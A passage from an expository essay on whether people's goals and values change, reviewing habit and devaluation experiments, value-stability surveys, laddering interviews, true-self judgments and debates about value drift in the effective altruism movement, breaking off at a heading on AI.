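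After training, the students had to show they knew which signal went with which reward. The researchers excluded 16 who didn't, leaving 107, of whom 55 had trained for one day and 52 for three. They told the students that one of the rewards would now cost them money. For gold, the message read, "From now on, acquiring GOLD will REDUCE your MONEY". The students rated how pleasant they found each reward, from −5 to 5, and went back to the task, this time without receiving any rewards.

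Both groups pressed much less for the reward that now cost them money and kept pressing for the other. The difference between the groups could have been due to chance (p = 0.17), so there was again no sign that longer training produces habits.

The researchers also measured how much more each student had cut back on the costly reward than on the other. They expected a single group that adapted to the change, but found two. One group of 71 students adapted strongly. The other 36 students adapted less, though most of them still cut back more on the costly reward. In the snack experiments, by contrast, most people barely adapted. If anything, longer training helped, since 77 per cent of the three-day students adapted strongly, compared with 56 per cent of the one-day students. The researchers suggest that students who knew the task better were less confused by the new rule.

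Even 36 is probably too high. Some of these students never pressed for the costly reward during the test. They had pressed so rarely during training that stopping hardly changed their score, so the analysis grouped them with the students who kept pressing.

The students who adapted less also tended to rate the costly reward as less unpleasant. Across all the students, the correlation between how much the reward had lost its appeal and how much they adapted was 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same pattern in the two earlier teams' data, with correlations of 0.20 for Pool's and 0.28 for Gera's. In both of those studies, how much less people liked the snack predicted whether they adapted, but how much less hungry they were did not, perhaps because someone can be full and still want crisps for later.

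These correlations are modest, and the researchers hadn't planned this part of the analysis. A student who still liked gold a little may have kept pressing for some other reason. But in the Málaga experiment, at least, the students gave their ratings before the test, so the ratings can't have come from students noticing that they were still pressing.

The researchers didn't include a group that ate snacks until they were full, so the change from food to money might itself explain why more people adapted. An explicit warning about losing money may also make people think harder than being full does. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reply that the experiments with the best evidence for habits also told people about the change. The results give us good reason not to infer a habit just because someone has carried on, especially if we haven't checked whether they still want the reward, but they don't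 prove that nobody in the snack experiments had a habit.

### Breaking the link in the laboratory

Devaluation makes an outcome unwanted but leaves the link between the action and the outcome intact. Researchers can also do the reverse, as in the example of the broken espresso machine. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) did this in three experiments with 50, 57 and 147 students, reported in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

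During training, pressing a key in any given second brought coins 60 per cent of the time, and not pressing brought nothing. The researchers then raised the odds for not pressing to 90 per cent without warning, and left the odds for pressing unchanged. The students still wanted the coins, but pressing had become the worse way to get them.

Each student practised much more with one signal than with another. In the largest experiment, students initially pressed in 91 per cent of the available seconds for both signals. After the change, the rate fell to 40 per cent for the more practised signal and 38 per cent for the other. Extra practice again had no reliable effect.

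The students who kept pressing tended to be those who believed that pressing still produced coins. Like Louis, they were acting on their beliefs, and as far as they knew, pressing still served its purpose. Someone may likewise stay in a career because they haven't noticed that it no longer serves the purpose they chose it for.

Other experiments do find habits, but mostly when people have very little time to respond. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, people switched between two sets of learned responses. When they responded within about a second, those with more training were more likely to fall back on the set they had practised most. This effect largely disappeared when they had two and a half to three seconds.

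In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, Watson, Gladwin and colleagues (2022) describe a game in which players had a fraction of a second to decide whether to collect ice creams from passing vehicles. Players made more mistakes when an ice cream's value had changed since training. The researchers compare these mistakes to driving towards your old office after you have moved to a new one. Longer training didn't make players less flexible, even under this time pressure.

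### From key presses to careers

If a few seconds of thought are usually enough to overrule a well-practised key press, habit alone is unlikely to keep Tomas in medicine for years after he has seen the epidemiology figures, because people have much longer than that to think about a career. Habit could more easily explain smaller things, such as why he still studies Portuguese on the 7.40 train. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there even when it was stale, but the habit made no such difference in a meeting room.

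The laboratory experiments are also very short. One diary study, which de Wit and colleagues cite, found that people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, ranging from 18 to 254. We can't infer from three days of pressing keys what ten years in medicine would do. So the experiments' general failure to show that training makes people less flexible is only weak evidence against habits in ordinary life.

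They are even weaker evidence about whether means turn into ends. Allport's examples of functional autonomy were things like music and the sea, and nobody expects people to come to love pressing a key in three days. If someone did, the test would count it as a habit, because they would keep pressing after the reward had lost its value. To tell the two apart, we would have to see whether they went out of their way to keep pressing, as with Tomas's Portuguese.

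The difficulty of knowing that a purpose has gone does carry over to life goals. The researchers chose the rewards, controlled what each key did and could tell people exactly what had changed, but they still missed some of people's reasons for pressing. Life goals usually have more purposes than a key press does, and the person may have told nobody about some of them.

Eder and Dignath give the example of a man who always has a beer when he comes home from work. One day his wife buys a brand he dislikes. If he drinks it anyway, we might call this a habit, since he no longer drinks for the taste. But the beer may still be part of how he enjoys his evening, so his drinking may depend on this more distant result even though it doesn't depend on the immediate one.

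Similarly, Tomas's goal may still serve a purpose even though its original one is gone. He may like the people he works with, or want a job that his family understands. Medicine may also have become a habit or an end in itself. To find out, we could ask whether he would stay if he had to work alone in a town where nobody cared what he did for a living. If he says he would leave, medicine was still serving a purpose other than the one he gave in his personal statement.

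## Is there a stable layer of basic values, and can people report it?

When we ask Tomas whether he would stay in medicine if nobody cared what he did for a living, we assume that he already has an answer and can tell us what it is. Sceptics doubt both assumptions. They think people often form their preferences only when asked, so there may be no fixed set of basic values from which their other goals derive.

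### The case against a fixed layer

Psychologists have found that people's preferences depend on how they are asked. Many people would rather play a bet with a high chance of a small prize than one with a low chance of a large prize, yet when asked to name a selling price for each, they often ask more for the second. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, treat these *preference reversals* as evidence that people often construct a preference while they are answering, from whatever cues they have. An earlier paper with the same title adds that people respond differently to different descriptions of the same choice. For instance, a patient might accept an operation when told that nine in ten people survive it, but refuse it when told that one in ten die.

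Simon (2008) suggests that people construct preferences to serve the decision in front of them, and that these preferences don't bind them later. If so, Nadia may have come to care more about suffering because it made choosing between medicine and public health easier, then cared less about it once she had chosen. The weights of 5 and 5 in her sum would then describe her values only while she was deciding.

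In *The Mind is Flat*, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater goes further and denies that we have an inner library of beliefs, values and desires. He argues that we generate them in the moment from past experience. According to *Nick Chater's The Mind is Flat* (Collins, 2019), Chater thinks inner desires have no more guided anyone's actions than evil spirits have. Nautilus' *This Man Says the Mind Has No Depths* describes his opening example, in which Anna Karenina's train brakes in time and she survives. If she were asked why she had jumped, Chater thinks she would make up a story about herself, much as Tolstoy's readers make one up about her. On this view, Nadia's "I can do more good there" would also be a story, with no hidden motive that could make it true or false.

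Sceptics can also object to how people defend the idea of a fixed layer. Suppose Nadia says that her values have never changed. We remind her that she used to want to be a surgeon, and she replies that surgery was only ever a means. If she would say the same of anything she gave up, she would be using "value" to mean whatever hasn't changed yet. Nothing could then show that she was wrong, and we would learn nothing about her from her claim.

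In one online exchange, a commenter said that the values behind their goals had been fairly constant all their life, and that only their knowledge of the world had changed. Someone else asked what these values were made of, whether they had been there at birth, and how the commenter could know that anything fixed lay beneath their changing goals. The commenter answered that a value is a feeling we try to name. They said these feelings come partly from learning and partly from basic drives in the older parts of the brain, which the cortex tries to understand and predict. But they admitted that even the drives can change, as they do at puberty, and claimed only a vague sense of something fixed, or at least slow to change.

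Drives like hunger and the fear of pain probably last a lifetime, but nearly everyone has them, so they can't explain why Nadia wants to relieve suffering more than the student next to her does. If we counted only drives as basic values, Nadia could stop caring about other people and still have the same basic values. Mill's claim that everyone always wants happiness has the same problem.

The commenter also suggested testing a goal by imagining that it no longer served its purpose, as Nadia could with her medical licence. If you wouldn't want money that could buy nothing, money is a means for you now. This test answers the charge of circularity if people sort their goals into means and ends before they change them. If Nadia had said at sixteen that she wanted to be a doctor only because doctors help people, she could fairly call that goal a means when she left.

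### What the experiments leave open

Preference reversals are weaker evidence against basic values than they may seem. Everyone in the betting experiments presumably wants more money, whether they are choosing a bet or pricing one, but they judge how well an unfamiliar gamble serves that goal differently in the two tasks. So the experiments cast most doubt on the middle of a goal hierarchy, where people work out what their ends imply for a particular choice, and less doubt on whether there are ends at the top.

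The word "constructed" is also ambiguous. *Values and preferences*, a review article, argues that if it means only that context affects a preference, then all preferences are constructed. Nadia's concern for the sick would be constructed in this sense, because she feels it more on a ward than on a beach. It could still be stable, returning whenever she saw a ward over the next fifty years.

In *The Mind Is Flat*, a review of Chater's book, Bekinschtein (2018) likes the idea that we are always improvising but is bothered by the claim that we have no desires, motives or fears. One can accept that we improvise without accepting that claim. A jazz pianist may make up every solo on the spot and still be recognisable within a few bars. If people improvise their values from their past, and most of that past stays the same from one year to the next, their answers about their values should be fairly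 consistent too, and we can measure how consistent they are.

### Schwartz's circle

To avoid the circularity, researchers can write down a list of values first and then see whether people's answers change. They most often use a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who describes values as abstract ideals that guide people's lives. He originally proposed ten values, which he thinks are found everywhere, although people rank them differently.

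| Group | Values | Opposing group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Conservation |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Self-transcendence |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | Self-enhancement |

The tenth value, hedonism, falls between openness to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz arranges all ten in a circle. Neighboring values reflect similar motives, so people who care about one tend to care about the other, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Someone who cares a lot about safety and tradition, for example, will usually care less about excitement.

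The circle gives a rough idea of how far a person's values have moved. If Nadia used to care most about the patient in front of her and now cares most about strangers, she has moved from benevolence, which is concern for the people close to us, to the neighbouring value of universalism, which is concern for everyone. If she went into public health for influence over policy, she has moved to power, on the opposite side of the circle.

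In one of Schwartz's questionnaires, people rate 57 values from −1 (opposed to their own values) to 7 (of supreme importance). In another, they read descriptions of imaginary people and rate how similar each one is to them. Since most people rate nearly every value as at least somewhat important, researchers often find a person's priorities by subtracting their average rating from each of their ratings. One value's adjusted score can then rise only if others fall.

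### Do people's answers stay the same?

"Stable" can mean, among other things, that a group's average rating of a value stays the same or that its members stay in the same order. Suppose three students rate security at 2, 4 and 6 when they are twenty, and at 3, 5 and 7 when they are thirty. The average has risen by a point, but the students are still in the same order, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings is 1. If their later ratings were instead 6, 4 and 2, the average would not have changed, but the correlation would be −1. Researchers who reported only the average would miss that two of the three students' ratings had changed by four points.

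Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, who answered the same questions about their values seven times between 2008 and 2020. Participants' rank on a value relative to one another in 2008 correlated with their rank in 2020 at 0.44, averaged across nine values. Self-direction was the most stable (0.48) and power the least (0.38).

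The correlation after twelve years was 0.44, not much lower than the 0.53 found after just one year. If people's values had changed enough in one year to lower the correlation to 0.53, and had kept changing at that rate, hardly any correlation would have remained after twelve. Most of the instability therefore seems to come from careless answers, ambiguous questions or passing moods. If 0.53 is the highest correlation this questionnaire could produce, the twelve-year figure is about 83 per cent of that maximum (0.44 / 0.53). This estimate is rough, because some people's values may really have changed in the first year. People's answers seem to vary a good deal from day to day, as the sceptics would expect, while their underlying values change slowly.

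Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of the nine values at the start with their ranking at the end. The average correlation was 0.61, but it ranged from 1 for people whose order hadn't changed to −0.97 for someone whose order had almost reversed.

Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, surveyed 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart. Participants saw sets of five values and picked the most and least important in each set, rather than rating the values. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, followed 242 highly educated German peace activists and sympathisers from 1999, when they were 28 on average, to 2017.

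| Study | People | Interval | Correlation of rank among others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599 Dutch adults | 12 years | 0.44 on average |
| Lake and colleagues | 2,875 Australian adults | 2 years | 0.55 on average |
| Smallenbroek and colleagues | 242 German activists | About 3½ years between surveys | 0.48 to 0.69 |

Average levels also changed slightly. On a scale from 0 to 8, the activists' average for conservation rose from 4.67 to 5.16 over eighteen years, and their average for self-transcendence rose from 6.19 to 6.41. Openness to change dipped in their thirties and then recovered, perhaps because careers and small children left little room for adventure. Differences within the same person over time accounted for 42 to 45 per cent of the variation in the activists' scores, but steady trends explained only 3 to 6 per cent. Most of the rest must have been temporary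 ups and downs or measurement error.

Young adults change the most, which matters for a student like Nadia. Leijen's youngest group, who were 21 on average in 2008, had a correlation of only 0.34 for rank among others, and 0.25 for benevolence. As a group, they came to care more about security and less about excitement. These figures are imprecise because the group had only 106 people, but we can't assume that someone who wanted to help people at sixteen will want to as much, compared with her friends, at thirty.

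Some findings depend on which measure one looks at. *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* quotes an eight-year study of young adults that found "substantial stability" in their values, but Leijen and colleagues report that the participants came to value power more and achievement less on average. The younger Dutch groups valued hedonism more than the oldest group did, though no group's average changed over the twelve years. A single survey might have suggested that people lose interest in pleasure as they age.

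Lake and colleagues found that people are more consistent about the values they care about most. For power over resources, such as money, they estimated the correlation at 0.92 among people for whom the value was relatively important (around the 80th percentile) and 0.25 among those for whom it was relatively unimportant (around the 20th). Seventeen of the twenty values measured showed roughly this pattern. We would expect this if each person had a few lasting priorities and gave fairly arbitrary answers about everything else.

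Caring for others was an exception, with a correlation of 0.50 at both levels. Lake and colleagues suggest that nearly everyone feels social pressure to be kind, even if kindness isn't especially important to them. If they are right, we can't assume Nadia's wish to help people will last just because she ranks it first.

### What stable answers tell us about ends

These results count against the idea that people make up their values from nothing each time. The same people put security near the top in 2008 and again in 2020. A stored list of ends could explain this, but so could temperament, a settled way of life, or the memory of having always said that security matters. Lake and colleagues think that acting on a value strengthens it, so a value might last because someone has built a life around it. Chater could accept all this, since he thinks we draw on our past when we improvise.

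The questionnaires also don't measure whether people value something for itself or as a means to something else. Tomas might rate security at 7 for thirty years because he has always needed a salary to support his family. If his family became rich, he might stop caring about security at once. His stable score wouldn't show that he had valued security only as a means.

A change in a score is just as hard to interpret. After a burglary, Tomas may rate security higher because he now thinks it is at risk, even though losing his things would bother him no more than before. In Nadia's sum, this would be a change in his beliefs with his weights unchanged. A questionnaire that asks how important something is will tend to pick up changes in both.

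It can also miss specification, since Nadia could give "helpful" the top rating at both sixteen and twenty-one but mean different things by it. The broad groups hide other differences. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* puts hedonism, self-direction and stimulation in the same group, but when it compared people of different ages, it found that hedonism was steadily lower in older people, while the other two varied much less.

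Poor questions can also make values look less stable than they are. The Dutch survey measured power with a single item, "social recognition". In *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025) later checked how well questions from this survey measure Schwartz's values. They found reliable measures for eight of the ten, but not for power, so its low stability may be due more to the question than to changes in people's values.

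### Asking why until the answers run out

In *laddering*, an interviewer starts from something a person already wants and repeatedly asks why it matters, rather than giving them a list of values someone else has written, as a questionnaire does. Consumer researchers use it to find out why people buy things. In *Understanding the role of scientific evidence in consumer evaluation*, for example, interviewers asked people what they liked about natural remedies for arthritis and then kept asking, "Why is that important to you?"

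Suppose a friend tries this on Nadia, who says she wants a permanent job in public health. Asked why, she says she doesn't want to live from grant to grant, never knowing whether she could pay the rent. The friend asks why that matters, and she says she would lie awake worrying. When the friend asks why she minds that, she says nobody likes lying awake. The friend then asks what else a permanent job would give her. She says she could see a vaccination programme through to the end, and then fewer children would get measles. Asked why she wants that, she says she just does.

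Ralph Keeney, who studies how people make decisions, calls the ends and means in a single decision *fundamental objectives* and *means objectives*. Nadia's fundamental objectives seem to be peace of mind and fewer children with measles. The permanent job and paying the rent are means to these. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) say that fundamental objectives are for comparing options, while means objectives help people think of new ones. Once Nadia sees that she wants a permanent job partly to stop worrying about rent, she might consider getting a flatmate.

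Her friend can check the ladder by asking whether she would still want the job if somebody guaranteed her rent and the vaccination programme would go just as well without her. If she would, the ladder is missing something, perhaps her wish to do the work herself.

An objective can be fundamental to one decision without being an end in life. Someone choosing between two courses may treat a higher salary as the whole point, and then spend it on things they care about more. Laddering is meant to go further, but interviewers have no sure way to tell when to stop. In *Does religious faith contribute to the preservation of personal value system*, a study of people with schizophrenia, the interviewers stopped when someone couldn't or wouldn't give a new answer, or repeated an earlier one. They called the last new answer the "ultimate construct". But people also run out of answers because they are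 tired, embarrassed or unable to find the words, and if their reasons run in a circle, there is no last step.

The laddering method may also affect the result. *The Elderly Perceived Meanings and Values of Virtual Reality Leisure Activities* distinguishes *soft* laddering, in which an interviewer lets people answer freely, from *hard* laddering, in which people fill in each level, often on a questionnaire. An interviewer can follow up on an odd answer but may also hint at the expected one. A form with a space for "values" at the top encourages people to write something that sounds noble.

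We could test how reliable laddering is by having different interviewers question the same people months apart and comparing the ladders. Even close agreement would be hard to interpret in Nadia's case, because she has been explaining her career to relatives since she was sixteen and may be repeating a rehearsed answer. A ladder can also lead only to values above its starting point, so the results depend heavily on whether people can say what they want to begin with.

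### The objectives people leave out

Bond and colleagues tested this with business students facing decisions that mattered to them. The students first listed everything they wanted from the decision. They then saw a master list of about thirty possible objectives, ticked the ones relevant to them, and marked which of those they had already listed.

| Decision | Students | Objectives ticked | Already listed | Missed |
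|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a business school | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing a business school, with a ranking a week later | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

On average, the students had missed just over half of the objectives they later said were relevant. Many of the objectives they missed were important. In the second study, 35 per cent had failed to list the objective they ranked first, and 79 per cent had missed at least one of their top five. The students in the third study were looking for internships at the time and had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through, but they still missed as much as the others. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 and those they had listed at 7.4.

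Laziness doesn't seem to explain this. If it did, the students who listed the fewest objectives should have recognised the most on the master list, but in the first study there was no such pattern.

The experiments can't fully rule out that the master list created some of these objectives rather than reminding people of them. Someone who reads "allows me to meet interesting people" may decide on the spot that they want this. Bond and colleagues added an invented objective, mentoring other employees, to the final ratings, and the students gave it only 2.9, so they weren't agreeing to everything. But few summer interns expect to mentor anybody, and a more tempting invention might have scored higher.

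The researchers also didn't separate fundamental objectives from means, because the same objective can be fundamental for one person and a means for another. Many items on the internship list, such as making useful contacts, look like means. So the students may have known what they ultimately wanted but forgotten some of the ways to get it.

Even so, the results are a reason for caution when comparing what a person says at two different times. If Nadia didn't mention free evenings at sixteen but gives them as a reason for leaving medicine at twenty-one, her parents may think she has acquired a new value. But she might have ticked "free evenings" at sixteen if shown a list. To find out whether a value is new, we would have to ask about it directly both times.

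People can also get better at listing what they want. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) argue that people consider too narrow a range of objectives and don't think hard enough within that range. In their experiments, people listed more objectives, of similar quality, when they saw the names of categories to think about. Telling people that they had missed something important and challenging them to do better also helped. Nadia's friend could use categories too, by asking about money, family and health in turn before starting to ask why.

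### Deciding which changes reveal the true self

When someone's goals change, other people often have to judge whether the change reveals what that person really cared about, and their own morals can influence this judgement. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people are more likely to see a person's "true self" in behaviour they consider good than in behaviour they consider bad.

*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated two of the three original studies with 803 Americans. In the first, participants read about people who had changed for the better, for the worse, or in a morally neutral way, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. They then chose whether each change came from the person's true self (the deepest part of their being), from a "surface self" learned from others, or from neither. On average, they attributed 2.7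 of the four good changes to the true self, 2.1 of the four bad changes, and 1.5 of the four neutral ones.

The difference was large in some stories. When the change concerned alcoholism, 65 per cent saw the true self in a change for the better and 35 per cent in a change for the worse. But the direction made little difference in a story about a romantic partner, and the result was reversed in a story about a boss, where 44 per cent saw the true self in the change for the better and 59 per cent in the change for the worse. People may suspect that a boss who becomes nicer has something to gain.

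In the second study, participants read about changes that either liberals or conservatives would tend to welcome, such as a sexist who came to believe in equality or an atheist who became religious. They rated how much the person's true self had emerged on a nine-point scale.

| Participants | Changes in a liberal direction | Changes in a conservative direction |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
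| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Everyone had the same information about the people in the stories, so the difference must come from the participants.

Moral judgements also affect what people call a value. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) describes an earlier experiment about a man called Jim. In one version, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes gives in to an urge to discriminate, which he wishes he could lose. In the other, he believes in discrimination but sometimes gives in to an unwanted urge to treat people equally. Participants tended to say that the first Jim didn't value discrimination but that the second did value equality. Many philosophers hold that people value only what they approve of on reflection, so neither urge should count. The researchers propose that we assume everyone is good deep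 down, and count whatever seems to belong to that good self as one of the person's values.

This needn't be a mistake. If most people do want to be good, it is reasonable to guess that a reformed drinker has found what they wanted all along. But observers with different morals will make different guesses from the same evidence, and each will feel that they are only describing the person. Nadia's parents, who admire doctors, may think exhaustion made her leave, while her epidemiology lecturer may think she has discovered who she is.

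The participants read a few lines about strangers, but Nadia's parents have known her all her life, so the parents' own morals may influence their conclusions less. They could still check by imagining that she had left public health for medicine after two equally exhausting years. If they would then say that she had finally found herself, they should be slower to blame exhaustion now.

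## The dispute over value drift in effective altruism

Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, defines effective altruism as the project of looking for the best ways to help others and putting them into practice. This definition specifies a goal but not the means, so members can change almost everything they do and still believe they want what they always wanted. Other people, like Nadia's parents, can see the same changes and believe that the members' goals have changed.

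On 24 May 2022, Marisa published the forum post whose comments include the story of April and Autumn. Members of the movement tended to think that leaving it was value drift, that value drift was bad, and that leaving was therefore bad. Marisa replied that the movement's own values were drifting, so some people might leave in order to keep theirs. The post named four changes:

- *Longtermism*, which gives great weight to the long-run future, had become the movement's dominant value and perhaps its only one. With it came a focus on *existential risks*, which threaten humanity's survival or its future.
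- Members took more risks. They had gone into politics, for example, and some charities paid junior staff salaries that might look bad to outsiders.
- A smaller share of the money went to projects with good evidence behind them, and a larger share to long shots that would probably fail but do enormous good if they worked.
- Members had become less impartial, because money for building the community was paying for luxuries they didn't need. This worried Marisa most.

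Marisa didn't claim that the old values were better. She changed one item after publishing it, which had said that evidence-backed projects were getting less funding, because a reader pointed out that their total funding had grown and only their share had fallen. People had the same argument under another forum post, *EA 1.0 and EA 2.0*, where one writer guessed that nearly all the early global health charities had more money than in 2013 and another thought such totals were misleading. A falling share is weak evidence about values, since a family whose income doubles will usually spend a smaller share of it on food without caring any less about eating.

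### Core values or strategies?

One commenter replied that the changes on the list were changes in strategies for doing good, not in values. The commenter thought the movement's *core values* were things like seeking the truth, being humble about what one knows and having as much impact as possible. *Secondary values* follow from these together with beliefs about the world. Early members had given money to people in poor countries because they believed that everyone matters, and others were now putting future people first for the same reason. Another reader agreed, adding that many personal goals are extrapolations from more basic ones and serve as mental shortcuts.

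Marisa partly accepted this, explaining that the post had used "values" as a verb, for what the movement values in practice, and that most or all of the movement's abstract values were probably still in place. The commenter agreed that Marisa had noticed something important, and doubted that shared core values would be enough to hold people together. Someone who works on AI safety and someone who campaigns for farm animals may see the world so differently that they have little to talk about.

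The commenter's reply works better for some items on the list than for others. A member might switch to long shots because they now believe the odds are different, but they might also have become more willing to take risks, which is neither a belief nor a basic value. Longtermism is harder to call a strategy, because deciding whether "everyone" includes people who won't be born for a thousand years is specification, a decision about what the end means.

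The reply is weakest on impartiality, which itself looks like a core value. Members could defend the luxuries as a means, for instance if comfortable events attracted talented people or saved them time. But then they should want to know whether a cheaper venue would work as well.

The commenter also imagined newcomers to the movement accepting longtermism by default, without going through the reasoning behind it. They might then keep believing it even if the reasoning turned out to be wrong. The commenter thought helping people in poor countries was already a default of this kind, so the risk wasn't new.

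Two years later, MRo (2024), in *Why I'm leaving*, described the sort of departure Marisa had in mind. MRo had joined out of excitement about projects to improve the lives of all living beings. The people running those projects were still there, but they had become less visible as the community changed. MRo called it a story of growing apart, which doesn't settle how much MRo and the community had each changed.

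### Counting the people who drifted

Before Marisa's post, members had mostly worried about individuals drifting away from the movement. In *Empirical data on value drift*, Joey Savoie (2018) tried to estimate how often this happened by checking what had become of 38 people about five years after he met them. All 38 had considered themselves effective altruists for at least six months and had acted on it, for example by pledging part of their income or running a local group.

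Joey put 16 of the 38 people in a "50 per cent" group, who gave about half their income or made most of their big decisions with effective altruism as their first priority. The other 22 were in a "10 per cent" group, for whom it mattered but came behind other things. Five years later, 9 of the 16 and 8 of the 22 were still at roughly the same level, and nobody had moved up from the lower group. The remaining 21 had become less involved. People who had only switched causes didn't count as having drifted.

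Fewer people had left than this suggests. When a reader asked for details, Joey estimated that about three quarters of those who dropped out of the higher group had moved to the lower one. That would be about five of the seven, with the other two leaving altogether. The sample consisted of Joey's own acquaintances, which Joey suspected made drift look rarer than it was, because lasting friendships tend to be with dedicated people.

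The more serious difficulty is that the groups are based on what people gave and how they made decisions, which can change without a change in values. Someone who moves away from an active local group and does less may care less, or may find it harder to help. A reader pointed out that the figures fit both explanations. Joey agreed and suggested separating "value change" from "action change", but had used "value drift" for both because one would probably lead to the other over time. The reader thought actions usually change first and values follow, much as Bem's self-perception theory would predict.

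Joey illustrated the process with a fictional student, based on several real people. She belongs to a university group, which declines while she is away at an internship with an effective altruist organisation and never recovers. After a hard year of study, she starts seeing a man who doesn't share her interest in charity, and his family would like her to have a normal job. She goes into consulting, telling herself that it will build her skills and that she can donate. She spends her first pay on moving out and saves the next, and in the end she gives away little more than 1 per cent.

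She could have given a sensible reason, unrelated to her values, for each of these decisions. Yet by the end she no longer feels like an effective altruist. Her circumstances changed first, and her beliefs about what she could afford may have changed because it was convenient. It is hard to say when her ends changed, or whether they changed before she had built a life that served different ends.

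### Value drift and lifestyle drift

Darius Meissner's *Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift and lifestyle drift*, which responds to Joey's figures, distinguishes *value drift*, an internal change in someone's values or motivation, from *lifestyle drift*, in which external circumstances make it harder for them to act on the values they have. If Nadia left medicine because her funding ended, that would be lifestyle drift.

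People can easily mistake one for the other. The reader who had questioned Joey's figures had recently had a baby, and found other members kept assuming she no longer cared about doing good and might want to stay at home. Nobody asked the baby's father, who was also a member, whether he wanted to stay at home. She worried that the assumption could be self-fulfilling. Members often shared news of jobs and projects informally, so someone they thought had lost interest would hear about fewer of them.

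People may be unsure whether even their own values have drifted. One forum member who lived near San Francisco saw extreme inequality so often that it no longer caused a flash of frustration, and called this value drift. Someone replied that only the member's surroundings had changed, since a person whose values had changed wouldn't be worried about it. But the worry shows only that the member still *wants* to care about inequality, and people can go on wanting to care about something for some time after they have stopped caring.

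Other members objected to how the movement used the term "value drift". One critic complained that people nearly always used it to mean becoming less of an effective altruist, and never to mean becoming more altruistic or replacing one altruistic value with another. In a discussion that Marisa started, someone observed that everyone who joins the movement has drifted from other values. The forum's own entry on *Value drift* says that drift can be desirable, because people may become wiser.

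The same critic thought members confused leaving the community with caring less about others. Someone may stop donating because they have taken a pay cut to work for a charity, or because they had always planned to give most of their money early. James Winterford, another forum member, described two people who had left and become less altruistic, and five whose values may not have changed but who had left because they disliked the social atmosphere and thought the movement was failing at its stated goals.

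A defender of the usual meaning replied that people who write about value drift care about how much good members do. They would rather a donor gave 5 per cent of their income to a well-chosen fund than 10 per cent to a guide-dog charity, even if the donor who gave 10 per cent was more altruistic. That concern is reasonable, but it is about the effects of people's choices rather than their values. By this standard, someone who kept the same ends but made a bad mistake about charities would have drifted.

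### From drift to dropping out

Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on 'value drift'*, set aside the question of what value drift means and estimated a *drop-out rate* instead. People counted as having dropped out only if they had stopped both taking part in the community and doing the kinds of work it considers high-impact. Todd did not try to judge whether their reasons were good.

| People | Period | Result |
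|---|---|---|
| Joey's "50 per cent" group (16) | 5 years | 44% less involved, about 12% gone |
| Joey's "10 per cent" group (22) | 5 years | 64% less involved |
| Everyone at a 2014 weekend retreat (69) | 6 years | 14% gone |
| Speakers at the retreat (24) | 6 years | 4% gone |
| People who answered a 2014 survey (about 1,500) | 4 years | About 40% gone |

The survey estimate is the roughest. It compares the number of people who took the survey in 2014 with the 885 who took it in 2018 and said they had joined by 2014. This method counts members who skipped the 2018 survey as having left. It also misses some departures, because each person who had joined by 2014 but answered only in 2018 offsets someone who did leave.

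The speakers' low rate is also less reassuring than it looks. Todd notes that 20 of the 24 worked for effective altruist organisations, and expects people with friends or colleagues in the movement to be less likely to leave. Someone who had stopped caring could stay for the salary and the friendships, which would make their values look more stable than they are. Participation can also make values look less stable than they are, since someone like MRo could leave and still care as much as ever.

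### Asking people whether they had drifted

Interviews come closer to measuring values. Marisa Jurczyk interviewed 18 members of the movement for an undergraduate thesis, *Value drift in the effective altruism movement* (2019). She published a summary on the forum in February 2020, two years before the disputed post. Three of the 18 felt they had moved away from the movement's values, though none had left it entirely. One blamed conflict with other members, another blamed burnout, and the third blamed both burnout and leaving a city with an active group.

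Fifteen people said that losing their connection to the community could make them stop being effective altruists, and twelve mentioned competing values, such as family or comfort. Nine had switched causes at some point. People who felt they had drifted were not noticeably more or less likely to have switched than the others, so switching causes didn't seem to be a sign of drift.

Marisa also distinguished changes in *abstract* values, such as happiness, from changes in *concrete* ones, such as animal welfare or global health. The commenter's 2022 objection was, in effect, that the movement had changed only its concrete values. Another distinction is between *hierarchical* drift, in which someone reorders the same values, and *transformative* drift, in which they gain or lose a value.

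One interviewee's explanation shows how hard it is to apply these labels. This person had drifted, but attributed it not so much to valuing effective altruism less as to valuing "my health and my sanity a lot more". In Nadia's sum the two are equivalent, because only the ratio of the weights affects her choice. The interviewee then added that people who don't look after themselves get very little done. If that was the reason, health had become more important as a means of helping others, which is a change in belief.

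The people who had drifted furthest were the least likely to agree to an hour-long interview. Marisa asked participants to suggest others who had withdrawn from the movement, but only two of those agreed to be interviewed, and both were still substantially involved. The interviews also relied on people's memories of what they used to value. Measuring a change in values would have required asking members about their values when they joined and again years later, which neither Joey nor Todd nor Marisa did.

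### The turn towards AI

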